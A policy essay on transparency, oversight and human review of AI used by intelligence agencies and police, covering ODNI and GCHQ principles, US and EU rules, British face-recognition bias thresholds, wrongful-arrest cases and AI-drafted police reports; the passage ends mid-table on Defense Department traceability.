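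On paper, ODNI went further than DoD, whose principles do not mention the public. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* promise transparency about "AI methods, applications, and uses", but with several qualifiers:

- The transparency must be "appropriate".
- It is for "the public and our customers". An intelligence agency's customers are the officials and commanders who receive its reports.
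- It applies only "within the bounds of security, technology, and releasability by law and policy".
- It must be consistent with the agencies' older Principles of Intelligence Transparency, from 2015, which also promise "appropriate transparency".

Intelligence agencies need the limit for security, but the limit for policy is harder to defend, because the agencies write much of that policy themselves and could use it to withhold information that is neither secret nor protected by law. The principle also groups customers with the public, although a general with a security clearance can ask how a model reached its conclusion and a member of the public usually cannot. An agency could therefore tell its customers everything and the public almost nothing, and still claim to follow the principle.

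Elsewhere the ODNI principles are stronger than DoD's. They call for accountability for the "outcomes" of AI, a word DoD had deleted from its own text five months earlier. They also call for human judgement, especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. However, American courts have mostly held that the Constitution does not protect foreigners outside the United States, who are the main targets of foreign intelligence work.

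A companion document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), turns the principles into questions for staff, some of them good. Staff should ask how they mark AI outputs, how they would answer a customer who asks "How do you know this?", and whether an auditor could tell which version of a model produced a result. They should also ask who would investigate a complaint about a system and whether that person could stop its use. Israeli commanders in Gaza would have known more about their targets if someone had asked how AI outputs were marked.

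Like the defence principles, the framework covers only unwanted bias, because agencies deliberately design models to focus on foreign targets and to limit the use of information about Americans. It calls this "undesired bias" and defines the term to include bias that harms individuals or affects civil liberties.

But the framework is "not a checklist", and staff may decide that parts of it do not apply. It includes a question about what level of explainability a system needs but sets no minimum. Methods should be explainable "to the extent practicable", so that "users, overseers, and the public, as appropriate" can understand the results. The transparency principle does not mention overseers, but the framework lists them before the public.

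### The GCHQ paper of 2021

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI, in February 2021. The paper describes how AI could help against cyber attacks, child sexual abuse, trafficking and foreign disinformation. It presents these as possible uses and does not list systems in operation. One of GCHQ's stated values for its use of AI is to "explain publicly how and why we use AI, while protecting our genuine secrets".

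GCHQ was more open than ODNI about who would receive the rest of the information. It wrote that it must be able to show Parliament and other independent bodies that it obeys the law, and that four bodies provide "that transparency". In GCHQ's paper, transparency mainly means that overseers receive information on behalf of the people a system affects.

| Body | What it oversees | What the public can learn from it |
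|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office | The use of surveillance powers, including GCHQ's written assessments of how AI intrudes on privacy | An annual report without sensitive details |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Complaints from people who believe an agency has used covert techniques on them unlawfully | Judgments, though it can hear evidence in secret |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Operations, policy, spending and administration | Reports to Parliament with secret passages removed |
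| Information Commissioner's Office | Compliance with data protection law | Guidance and decisions, though national security exemptions limit its powers |

GCHQ also acknowledged that it is not always possible to work out which factors a deep learning model used. It responds by testing whether the method is valid and reliable, showing margins of error in a form that non-technical staff can read, and treating a model's conclusion about a person as one piece of evidence among others. An analyst should review what the software flags. This approach drew partly on the work of Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, who wrote a study of AI and national security that GCHQ commissioned from RUSI. GCHQ makes an exception to analyst review for cyber defence, where a firewall that waited for a person's approval would often act too late.

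The European website about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness but criticised the paper for offering vague ethics instead of a concrete approach based on human rights. It also questioned how GCHQ treats the requirement in European human rights law that intrusions on privacy be "necessary in a democratic society". GCHQ's summary makes this test look easy to meet because it explains "necessary" as pursuing a legitimate aim, which the European Court of Human Rights treats as a separate question. But GCHQ's fuller explanation also requires that analysts have no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way, and that the intrusion be proportionate.

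The criticism applies more strongly to the parts of the paper about AI itself. GCHQ promises fairness and says it will minimise bias, but does not say how much bias would be too much. It planned to put its standards for developers in an internal policy, so outsiders would have nothing specific to compare its conduct with.

### What cleared overseers can examine

British overseers can examine a lot of what intelligence agencies do. A judicial commissioner must approve an interception warrant, and inspectors can audit the assessments that GCHQ writes before it trains a model on operational data or uses one to analyse such data. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioners and inspectors.

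In the United States, the law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities. Inspectors general audit programmes from inside the government, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews some kinds of surveillance, usually after hearing only the government's side. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes and has published detailed reports on surveillance. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

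Much less is publicly known about what these bodies have found out about AI. ODNI's two documents and the GCHQ paper cite no overseer's findings on a particular AI system. The GCHQ paper quotes praise from Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, but he was talking about British privacy law in 2018. Overseers also keep many of their findings secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an overseer examined a model and found nothing wrong or never examined it.

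Overseers with access to an agency's files also need to ask about accuracy, not just legal authority. Suppose an agency screens a million accounts to find 100 that belong to terrorists. Its model finds 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged account in a hundred belongs to a terrorist. An inspector who checked only the purpose and the warrant would see a legitimate search for terrorists, but knowing the error rate might lead the inspector to conclude that the intrusion was disproportionate, or that the agency should do more checks before an analyst opens anyone's messages.

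### How general rules leave these agencies out

Many of the general laws that people can use to get information about a government's AI exempt national security. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it also covers a private company that runs such a system for an intelligence service. One reason for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

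The EU AI Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for that purpose. If an agency lends a national security system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use, although it has separate exceptions for the police. It also applies to a product that a company sells for both civilian and national security purposes. But the Act sets no disclosure rules for a system that an intelligence service uses only for its own national security work.

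The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, states do not have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. This exemption is broader than the EU's, which uses the word "exclusively", because a system could serve several purposes and still be related to national security. The convention does not cover national defence.

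The United States has separate rules for national security systems, which include systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or in weapons. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the general AI rules for federal agencies. When members of the public objected that the general rules left out national security systems, OMB (2024) replied that the risks needed proper management, but that its legal authorities made it inappropriate to cover these systems in those rules.

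The exclusion also applies to federal agencies' lists of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure, but exempts AI in national security systems and any AI used "within the Intelligence Community". The second exemption would cover even routine administrative uses, such as scheduling cleaners.

### NSM-25 and its framework

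President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024 to fill this gap and to speed up the use of AI. The White House (2024) argued in the memorandum that losing the American lead in AI would harm human rights and democratic norms as well as security. It published the detailed rules separately in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

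The framework banned certain uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, or to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone. They could not give AI the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove people from actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

These bans were narrower than they first appeared. An agency could track a protester if the protest was not its only reason. It could infer people's emotions if it had a "lawful and justified reason". Several bans applied only to uses that were already unlawful, so they mainly served to remind engineers and managers of the law.

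The rules for "high-impact" uses probably mattered more. These were uses in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously affect security, rights or safety, such as identifying people in real time by biometrics alone or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. From April 2025, an agency had to assess such a system's risks and data quality, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias before using it. The agency could use the system only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

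An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards, but not the bans, for up to a year at a time, including where the safeguards would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the president's national security adviser within three days.

Most of this information stayed inside the government. Agencies sent their annual inventories of high-impact uses to the national security adviser. But the framework also required the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defence to publish the number of waivers every year. Departments had to publish any categories they added to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, and oversight officials had to release their annual reports as far as secrecy allowed.

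The framework came closest to the OECD's idea of transparency in its rules for the government's own staff. Where the law allowed, agencies had to tell employees when AI had informed a decision against them, such as refusing them access to classified information, and had to offer an appeal where practicable. It gave no similar right to the people agencies watched, such as travellers they classified as suspected terrorists.

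### What remained after June 2026

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the framework, which existed to carry out NSM-25. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The table compares the framework with the public text of NSPM-11.

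| Subject | Framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| Religion, ethnicity and similar traits | No inferring them from biometrics alone | No specific rule |
| Reports based only on AI output | A warning to the reader | No specific rule |
| Estimates of civilian casualties | Rigorous testing and trained staff responsible for the estimate | No specific rule |
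| Speech and ideology | No unlawful suppression of free speech | No censoring of free speech or embedding of "ideological bias" |
| Checks before use | Assessment of risks to people, plus testing | Testing of security and functionality |
| Public reporting | Annual number of waivers, plus other lists and reports | Left to a later policy |

The new memorandum also requires agencies to respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law when they use AI, and makes agency heads accountable for this. These commitments mostly repeat existing law. The ban on unlawful surveillance, for example, does not help an analyst decide whether a new kind of surveillance is lawful.

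The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected that the memorandum contains no comparable framework for protecting rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticised the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since non-citizens in the United States have these protections too. The wording does not let agencies lawfully ignore non-citizens' protections, but it might lead staff to overlook them.

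The 2020 intelligence principles are older than NSM-25, so the rescission probably did not affect them. They are still on the intelligence community's public website, although ODNI has moved its own copy to an archive that it no longer updates. NSPM-11 requires agencies to bring their existing policies into line with it once the new guidance is out.

That guidance had the same September deadline as the new directive on autonomous weapons. The White House told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a policy on governing AI in these systems, with reporting requirements. No such policy appears to be public as of early December. The two bodies may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

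The committee writing the replacement policy works mainly on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, so it has more experience securing systems against attackers than protecting people from harm caused by those systems. But the policy should match the general federal rules where appropriate, and OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* tells agencies to keep strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy. The replacement could therefore restore some of what the framework required.

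Intelligence officials have also gained influence over AI policy in general. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI work in October and leads a task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. As director, he is also legally required to protect intelligence sources and methods.

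### Is cleared oversight real accountability?

Intelligence agencies have a serious argument that disclosure to independent inspectors can count as transparency. GCHQ points out that its adversaries work in secret, so its own staff often must as well, and that independent bodies check that they obey the law. An inspector who reads a warrant and the assessment behind it learns far more than a citizen could from a published summary. Inspectors can also return the next year to check whether the agency has fixed a problem. A company that publishes a report on its AI may face much less scrutiny than GCHQ does.

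These bodies also appear willing to rule against an agency. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5, the British domestic security service, had unlawfully held people's data for several years up to 2019. But senior MI5 staff had known of problems for years before they told the commissioner. Overseers depend heavily on agencies to tell them where to look, and this may be a bigger problem with AI, since a model can make mistakes that the agency itself has not noticed.

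Critics can argue that oversight by people with security clearances, even when it is real, does not replace transparency. The tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect unlawful surveillance, but someone wrongly flagged by a model may never suspect anything. Voters also cannot judge whether the overseers are doing their work well. And a government can weaken this oversight without the public seeing the effects, as it could when the American privacy board lost its quorum.

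The strongest reply to the agencies is that they could publish more without exposing a source. An enemy would learn almost nothing about how a system works from the number of waivers in force, the number of AI systems that inspectors examined in a year, or how many of those the inspectors told the agency to change.

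## Transparency and human review in policing

Police need less secrecy than intelligence agencies because they arrest people openly, and prosecutors have to defend the evidence in court, where the accused can challenge it. A person arrested because of a software error knows about the arrest, but may not know about the software. Police should therefore find it easier than intelligence agencies do to explain their use of AI to the people it affects.

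### Police principles in Britain and at INTERPOL

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents the heads of British police forces, endorsed a set of AI principles on 28 September 2023. Under its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023), everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give the principles "due regard". In English law, this phrase usually means that people must consider something properly but may then decide against it. UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI* reports that chief constables and police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee most forces, are responsible for upholding the principles.

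*Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), from CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, summarises the Covenant's strong promises. Police forces should practise "Maximum Transparency by Default", let third parties investigate an algorithm as an adversary would, and keep a human as the final decision-maker wherever AI affects the public.

The international equivalent is a toolkit that INTERPOL (2023) launched with UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime and justice. Its *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* sets out five core ethical principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Transparency and human control are "instrumental" principles that serve human autonomy. Police must always uphold the core principles, but they may compromise on an instrumental one when it conflicts with another,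 as long as they record the decision.

British officials then had to turn the Covenant into instructions for staff. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, did this in guidance that includes *Deciding when to use AI* (2025). Individual forces also write their own rules, such as Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026). The table compares the British wording with INTERPOL's.

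| Document | Transparency | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant, as CENTRIC summarises it | "Maximum Transparency by Default" | "A human as the ultimate decision-maker" where AI affects the public |
| College of Policing guidance | "Relevant personnel" can understand and assess a system | The human "makes the decision advised by AI, aware of its risks and limitations" |
| Surrey Police and Sussex Police policy | "Good practice"; citizens are aware of the AI "if relevant" | "Human challenge and oversight" in all use of AI |
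| INTERPOL principles | Police tell affected people that they used AI, but withhold what "could compromise law enforcement work" | Humans have "the last word regarding certain decisions" |

The British commitment to transparency became weaker as it was adapted for the police officers who have to keep it. The College of Policing explains transparency largely as explainability for "relevant personnel", the same phrase the US Department of Defense used for traceability. Under the College's *Governance* guidance, forces should publish documents "where appropriate" and balance openness against cybersecurity. Independent scrutiny is advisory, so a chief constable can deploy a system despite an ethics committee's objections. In UK Policing's *Police Industry Charter*, an agreement with suppliers, "Maximum Transparency by Default" refers to products that their users can understand and explain, which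 helps the police but gives suspects no information.

INTERPOL's text is the most generous to people outside the force. It links transparency to the right to a fair trial and recommends that suspects, victims and others be able to ask for more information about a system. It also responds well to the worry that openness helps criminals, arguing that general information about the type of algorithm and its data is no more useful to them than knowing that a street has cameras. But the text is advice, and a force that ignores it faces no penalty.

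All four texts call for a human to decide. INTERPOL adds that the human needs a proper understanding of the system and some independence, while the Surrey and Sussex policy requires enough training for staff to spot errors. The College's wording would still allow an officer to accept the software's advice every time.

### The police exceptions in the EU AI Act

Unlike purely national security systems, police AI is subject to the limits in the EU AI Act, though with exceptions.

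The best-known limit is on real-time face recognition, in which cameras scan people in a public place and software compares their faces with a watchlist as they pass. Article 5 has banned the police from using it since February 2025, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

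Even then, a national law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency the police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Police may search recorded footage under lighter rules. They normally need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime, which is much of what detectives want the software for.

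The Act also allows an exception to its strictest rule on human review, which generally bars anyone from acting on a remote face match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law may drop it for police, border and immigration authorities, which have the most power over the people it protects.

The Act also creates a public database of high-risk AI systems. Police, border and immigration systems go into a secure section, where entries contain less information and only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read them. A citizen could look up software that a public authority uses to assess benefit claims, but not software that police use to identify suspects. This resembles oversight of intelligence agencies, where officials receive information on the public's behalf. In November 2025,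 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those on registration and the two-person check.

### How a face match works

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person usually produce similar lists. It compares the police's picture with each picture in a database and calculates a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. The police or the supplier choose a threshold, and the software returns any picture that scores above it as a candidate.

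Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches a month, and the culprit's photograph is in the database for 600 of them and absent for the other 400. The figures below are invented, but real systems follow the same pattern.

| Threshold | Culprit found (of 600) | Culprit missed (of 600) | Searches that return only innocent people (of 400) |
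|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 594 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 570 | 30 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 480 | 120 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes 39 of the 40 misleading searches but loses 114 culprits. Detectives will complain when their searches come back empty, but the police may never notice the benefit, because nobody counts the innocent people whom officers did not question.

A similarity score is not the probability that the software has found the right person. INTERPOL's text blurs this distinction when it describes a 99% threshold as the software being "99% confident" that two pictures match. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the scores. A larger database also makes a false match more likely. If the chance that a stranger's photograph scores above the threshold were one in a billion, about one in every 50 searches of 19 million photographs would still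 return an innocent person.

An officer then has to check the candidates. In the example, if officers wrongly accept one in ten of the misleading results, four innocent people a month become suspects at a threshold of 0.5, and about one every ten months at 0.7. The check is difficult because most people are poor at matching photographs of strangers, and the software returns the few faces among millions that most resemble the culprit, which are the ones an officer is most likely to get wrong. Automation bias can make such mistakes more likely.

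### The threshold on Britain's national database

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, a trained operator compares the candidates it returns with the original image and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again and must look for other evidence. The results count as intelligence, not evidence. The second check is not fully independent, because the officer receives a match that a trained colleague has already confirmed.

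The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. If the right person's picture was in the database, the software found it in more than 99% of searches. Quinn reports on the technology news site Digit that the false positive identification rate (the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the laboratory measured these rates at a lower threshold setting.

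Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to describe how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The council ordered forces to raise the threshold for a match to a level that greatly reduced the bias, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic now produced little, and the council reversed its order the following month.

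At 25,000 searches a month, the drop would mean about 10,500 more searches with no result. Some of the candidates no longer returned were surely culprits, though the published figures do not show how many. But instead of going back to the old setting, the council could have kept the higher threshold for ordinary cases and allowed a lower one, with extra checks, for murders or missing children. It could at least have told the regulator.

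The police and the Home Office did not do so for more than a year. Emily Keaney, the deputy information commissioner, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with both. The Home Office published the findings on 4 December 2025. The police chiefs had endorsed "Maximum Transparency by Default" before all this happened. The police and crime commissioners who lead on the subject concluded in a statement from their association, the APCC, that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was then in use.

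The council's documents record no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. This is some evidence that the human checks work, but forces reported the figure themselves, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

Choosing the threshold carefully can remove most of the bias in some systems. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had earlier tested different software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge University, reports that at a setting of 0.6 or above the Metropolitan Police's live system made very few false matches, with no statistically significant difference by race, age or sex. Thresholds are not comparable between products, so 0.6 might not be fair on the national database.

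The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it describes as free of significant bias. In December 2025 it planned to start operational tests early in 2026. According to its latest announcement, the algorithm will be available to forces from 2027. Officers will therefore probably have used the old one for more than two years after their chiefs learned about the problem.

### When a lead becomes an arrest

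American police departments that use face recognition commonly tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. State police had given detectives his name in a report with a warning, in capital letters, that it was not grounds for an arrest.

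The detectives looked for more evidence by putting Williams's photograph in a line-up and showing it to a security contractor, who picked him out. But she had seen only the video of the theft, not the theft itself. The software had matched Williams to the video because he resembled the man in it, and she chose him for the same reason, so her identification added almost nothing. A real eyewitness can make the same mistake, because a line-up built around a software match contains one person whom the software selected for looking like the culprit. The match and the identification may then be recorded as two pieces of evidence, although both rest on the same resemblance.

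A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 suggests that such shortcuts are common. Reporters examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases despite internal rules requiring it. Checking an alibi or comparing fingerprints would have cleared most of the wrongly arrested people the reporters identified.

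CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was looking after four small children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, concerns police reliance on a match from a private security system. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers.

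The dozen or so known cases are few compared with the number of searches American police run, and mistaken eyewitnesses have sent far more innocent people to prison. But in most of the known cases, the accused proved their innocence and found a lawyer. Someone who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail would not be counted.

### Rules that courts could enforce

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that address what went wrong in his case. Police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person's photograph in a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Detectives had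 already received a warning not to treat a match as proof. The settlement added specific steps they must follow, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the detective relied on a face match, although the department's policy allowed matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also declined, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages. This is one trial judge's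 early ruling, and Osorio still has to prove his allegations. But if other courts follow it, officers who break a leads-only policy will risk personal liability.

Some American lawmakers and judges have also acted on the two principles directly. A 2024 Maryland law forbids police to arrest someone solely on the basis of a face recognition match. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to details of the face recognition system that had led police to him, including its error rates. The ruling gave him the transparency that the OECD principles intended for people affected by AI, and it did so under the ordinary rules on criminal evidence.

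The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that police cameras had scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street and later at a protest. The force had used live face recognition many times to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and it immediately deleted the data of people who did not match.

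The court found the force's use of the system unlawful on three grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The force's assessment of the risks to personal data was inadequate. The force had also failed in its equality duty, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that the supplier might have commercial reasons for keeping its training data confidential, but this did not excuse the force from checking.

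South Wales Police argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges held that this did not satisfy the equality duty, and that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. They therefore rejected human review as a substitute for testing the software.

But *Bridges* did not stop live face recognition. The court rejected the argument that the two uses had been disproportionate, and the force resumed after rewriting its policies. Police elsewhere have since expanded their use of the technology. The judgment probably led to better testing, since the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the laboratory's 2023 study the year after the ruling. That improvement had limits, because in the later dispute over the national database, forces had evidence of bias and still went back to the old setting.

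### Police reports that AI drafts

In 2024 Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One, which uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a police report written in the officer's voice. The officer fills in missing details, corrects the text and signs it. The report can determine whether prosecutors bring charges, and at trial months later, officers often rely on their reports to remember what happened.

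The human review here consists of the officer signing the report. To judge how careful that review was, a defence lawyer would want to compare the software's first draft with the signed version. It would matter a great deal to the accused if the officer had signed the draft unchanged, including a threat that isn't in the recording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the first draft. It quoted an Axon product manager telling police that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. As a result, nobody could reliably tell which sentences of a finished report the software had written.

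Axon's design can reasonably be defended because officers have always thrown away rough notes, and the camera footage survives as a better record of events than any draft. But the footage can show only whether the report is accurate, not whether the officer checked it, and it misses some of what officers see.

In Heber City, Utah, AI software that police were testing wrote a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A tired officer would catch that error but might miss a remark attributed to the wrong person. Because officers might miss such errors, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that it would not accept AI-drafted narratives. The benefit is also uncertain, as a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department found that the software did not help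 officers write reports faster.

Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires a disclosure on any police report written with generative AI and requires the officer to certify that they have checked it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a disclosure and a signature, and also makes departments keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. A defence lawyer in California can therefore ask for evidence of what the officer changed, while a lawyer in Utah may have only the officer's word that the check took place. Police control the California records, so the rule's value will depend on whether courts order departments to hand over the drafts.

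### The case for police AI and the plans for a British law

The British government argues that face recognition catches dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, some for rape and kidnap. The Metropolitan Police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier, and 21% fewer offences linked to violence against women and girls. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the technology helped officers stop 86 registered sex offenders, and they arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions.

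The arrests are the strongest part of this case because the cameras led police directly to wanted suspects. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, since crime can fall for many other reasons and the announcement does not compare Croydon with a similar area without cameras. It also does not report how many people the cameras wrongly flagged. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, told reporters that officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity. He took the Metropolitan Police to court.

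Supporters of tighter rules do not need to deny these benefits. The police could accept somewhat fewer leads in return for fewer false ones, as they did for a month in 2024. But the police lose leads when the threshold is higher, while the false leads from a lower threshold harm other people, which is a reason for someone outside the police to set the limit.

The government now plans to do some of this by statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, promises specific powers and duties for the police and a new independent oversight body. That body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology if it breaks the rules. The law would restrict face recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be, and would require independent tests for bias by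 age, sex and race. A statutory code of practice would follow.

William Webster, the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said they leave open how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular technology works, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He expects the details in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet presented to Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

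The government has not announced whether the new body will set the similarity threshold or whether forces will have to publish it. A bias test is little evidence of fairness in daily use unless the police use the threshold at which the software passed.

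## How a principle becomes a procedure

British police chiefs endorsed "Maximum Transparency by Default" and then did not tell the regulator about a known bias for more than a year. A principle changes daily work only when someone turns it into a task, assigns the task to a named person and decides what happens if that person does not do it. The US Department of Defense has published much of its attempt to do this, so readers can trace one of its AI principles almost all the way to a contract.

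### From five principles to 64 tasks

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, took the first step in a memorandum of 26 May 2021. She reaffirmed the five principles and applied them to AI "of any scale", in business as well as in war. As the Department of Defense text shows, she also set out six "foundational tenets":

- Governance: structures and processes for oversight, with incentives to adopt Responsible AI.
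- Warfighter trust: training, testing and monitoring that give users good reason to rely on a system.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: tools, policies and guidance for the whole process of developing and buying AI.
- Requirements validation: including Responsible AI in the official requirements for new systems.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with universities, industry and allies.
- Workforce: recruiting and training people who understand Responsible AI.

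The principles describe what an AI system and its users should be like, while the tenets describe what DoD has to build as an organisation. This change is sensible because an engineer needs time, training and a form to fill in to document a dataset properly. But none of the six tenets mentions traceability, bias or the ability to switch a system off.

Hicks told a working council of colonels and civilians of similar rank, from offices across DoD, to write a detailed plan within 150 days. She signed the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline. The Pathway divides the tenets into 64 tasks, which DoD calls "lines of effort", and assigns these tasks to particular offices.

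The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains the division of labour in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, writes the guidance. The military services and defence agencies carry it out and must find the staff and other resources themselves. An Army programme manager therefore gets advice from CDAO but money and orders from the Army. In August 2025 DoD moved CDAO down a level, so it now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary.

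Outsiders cannot easily see what a service does with the guidance. The Department of the Air Force lists DoD's 2021 memorandum on its public strategy page, but the summary there describes the Pathway instead. Its own AI strategy is on the same page, but only people with a DoD access card can open it.

### Traceability at every level

Suppose an Army office wants to buy software that spots vehicles in drone video. The table follows the "traceable" principle from its adoption in 2020 to the contract the office should eventually sign.

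| Level | What it adds | Who has to act | What obliges the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle, 2020 | "Relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding"; methods, data sources and documentation are auditable | All of DoD | A general commitment without a procedure |
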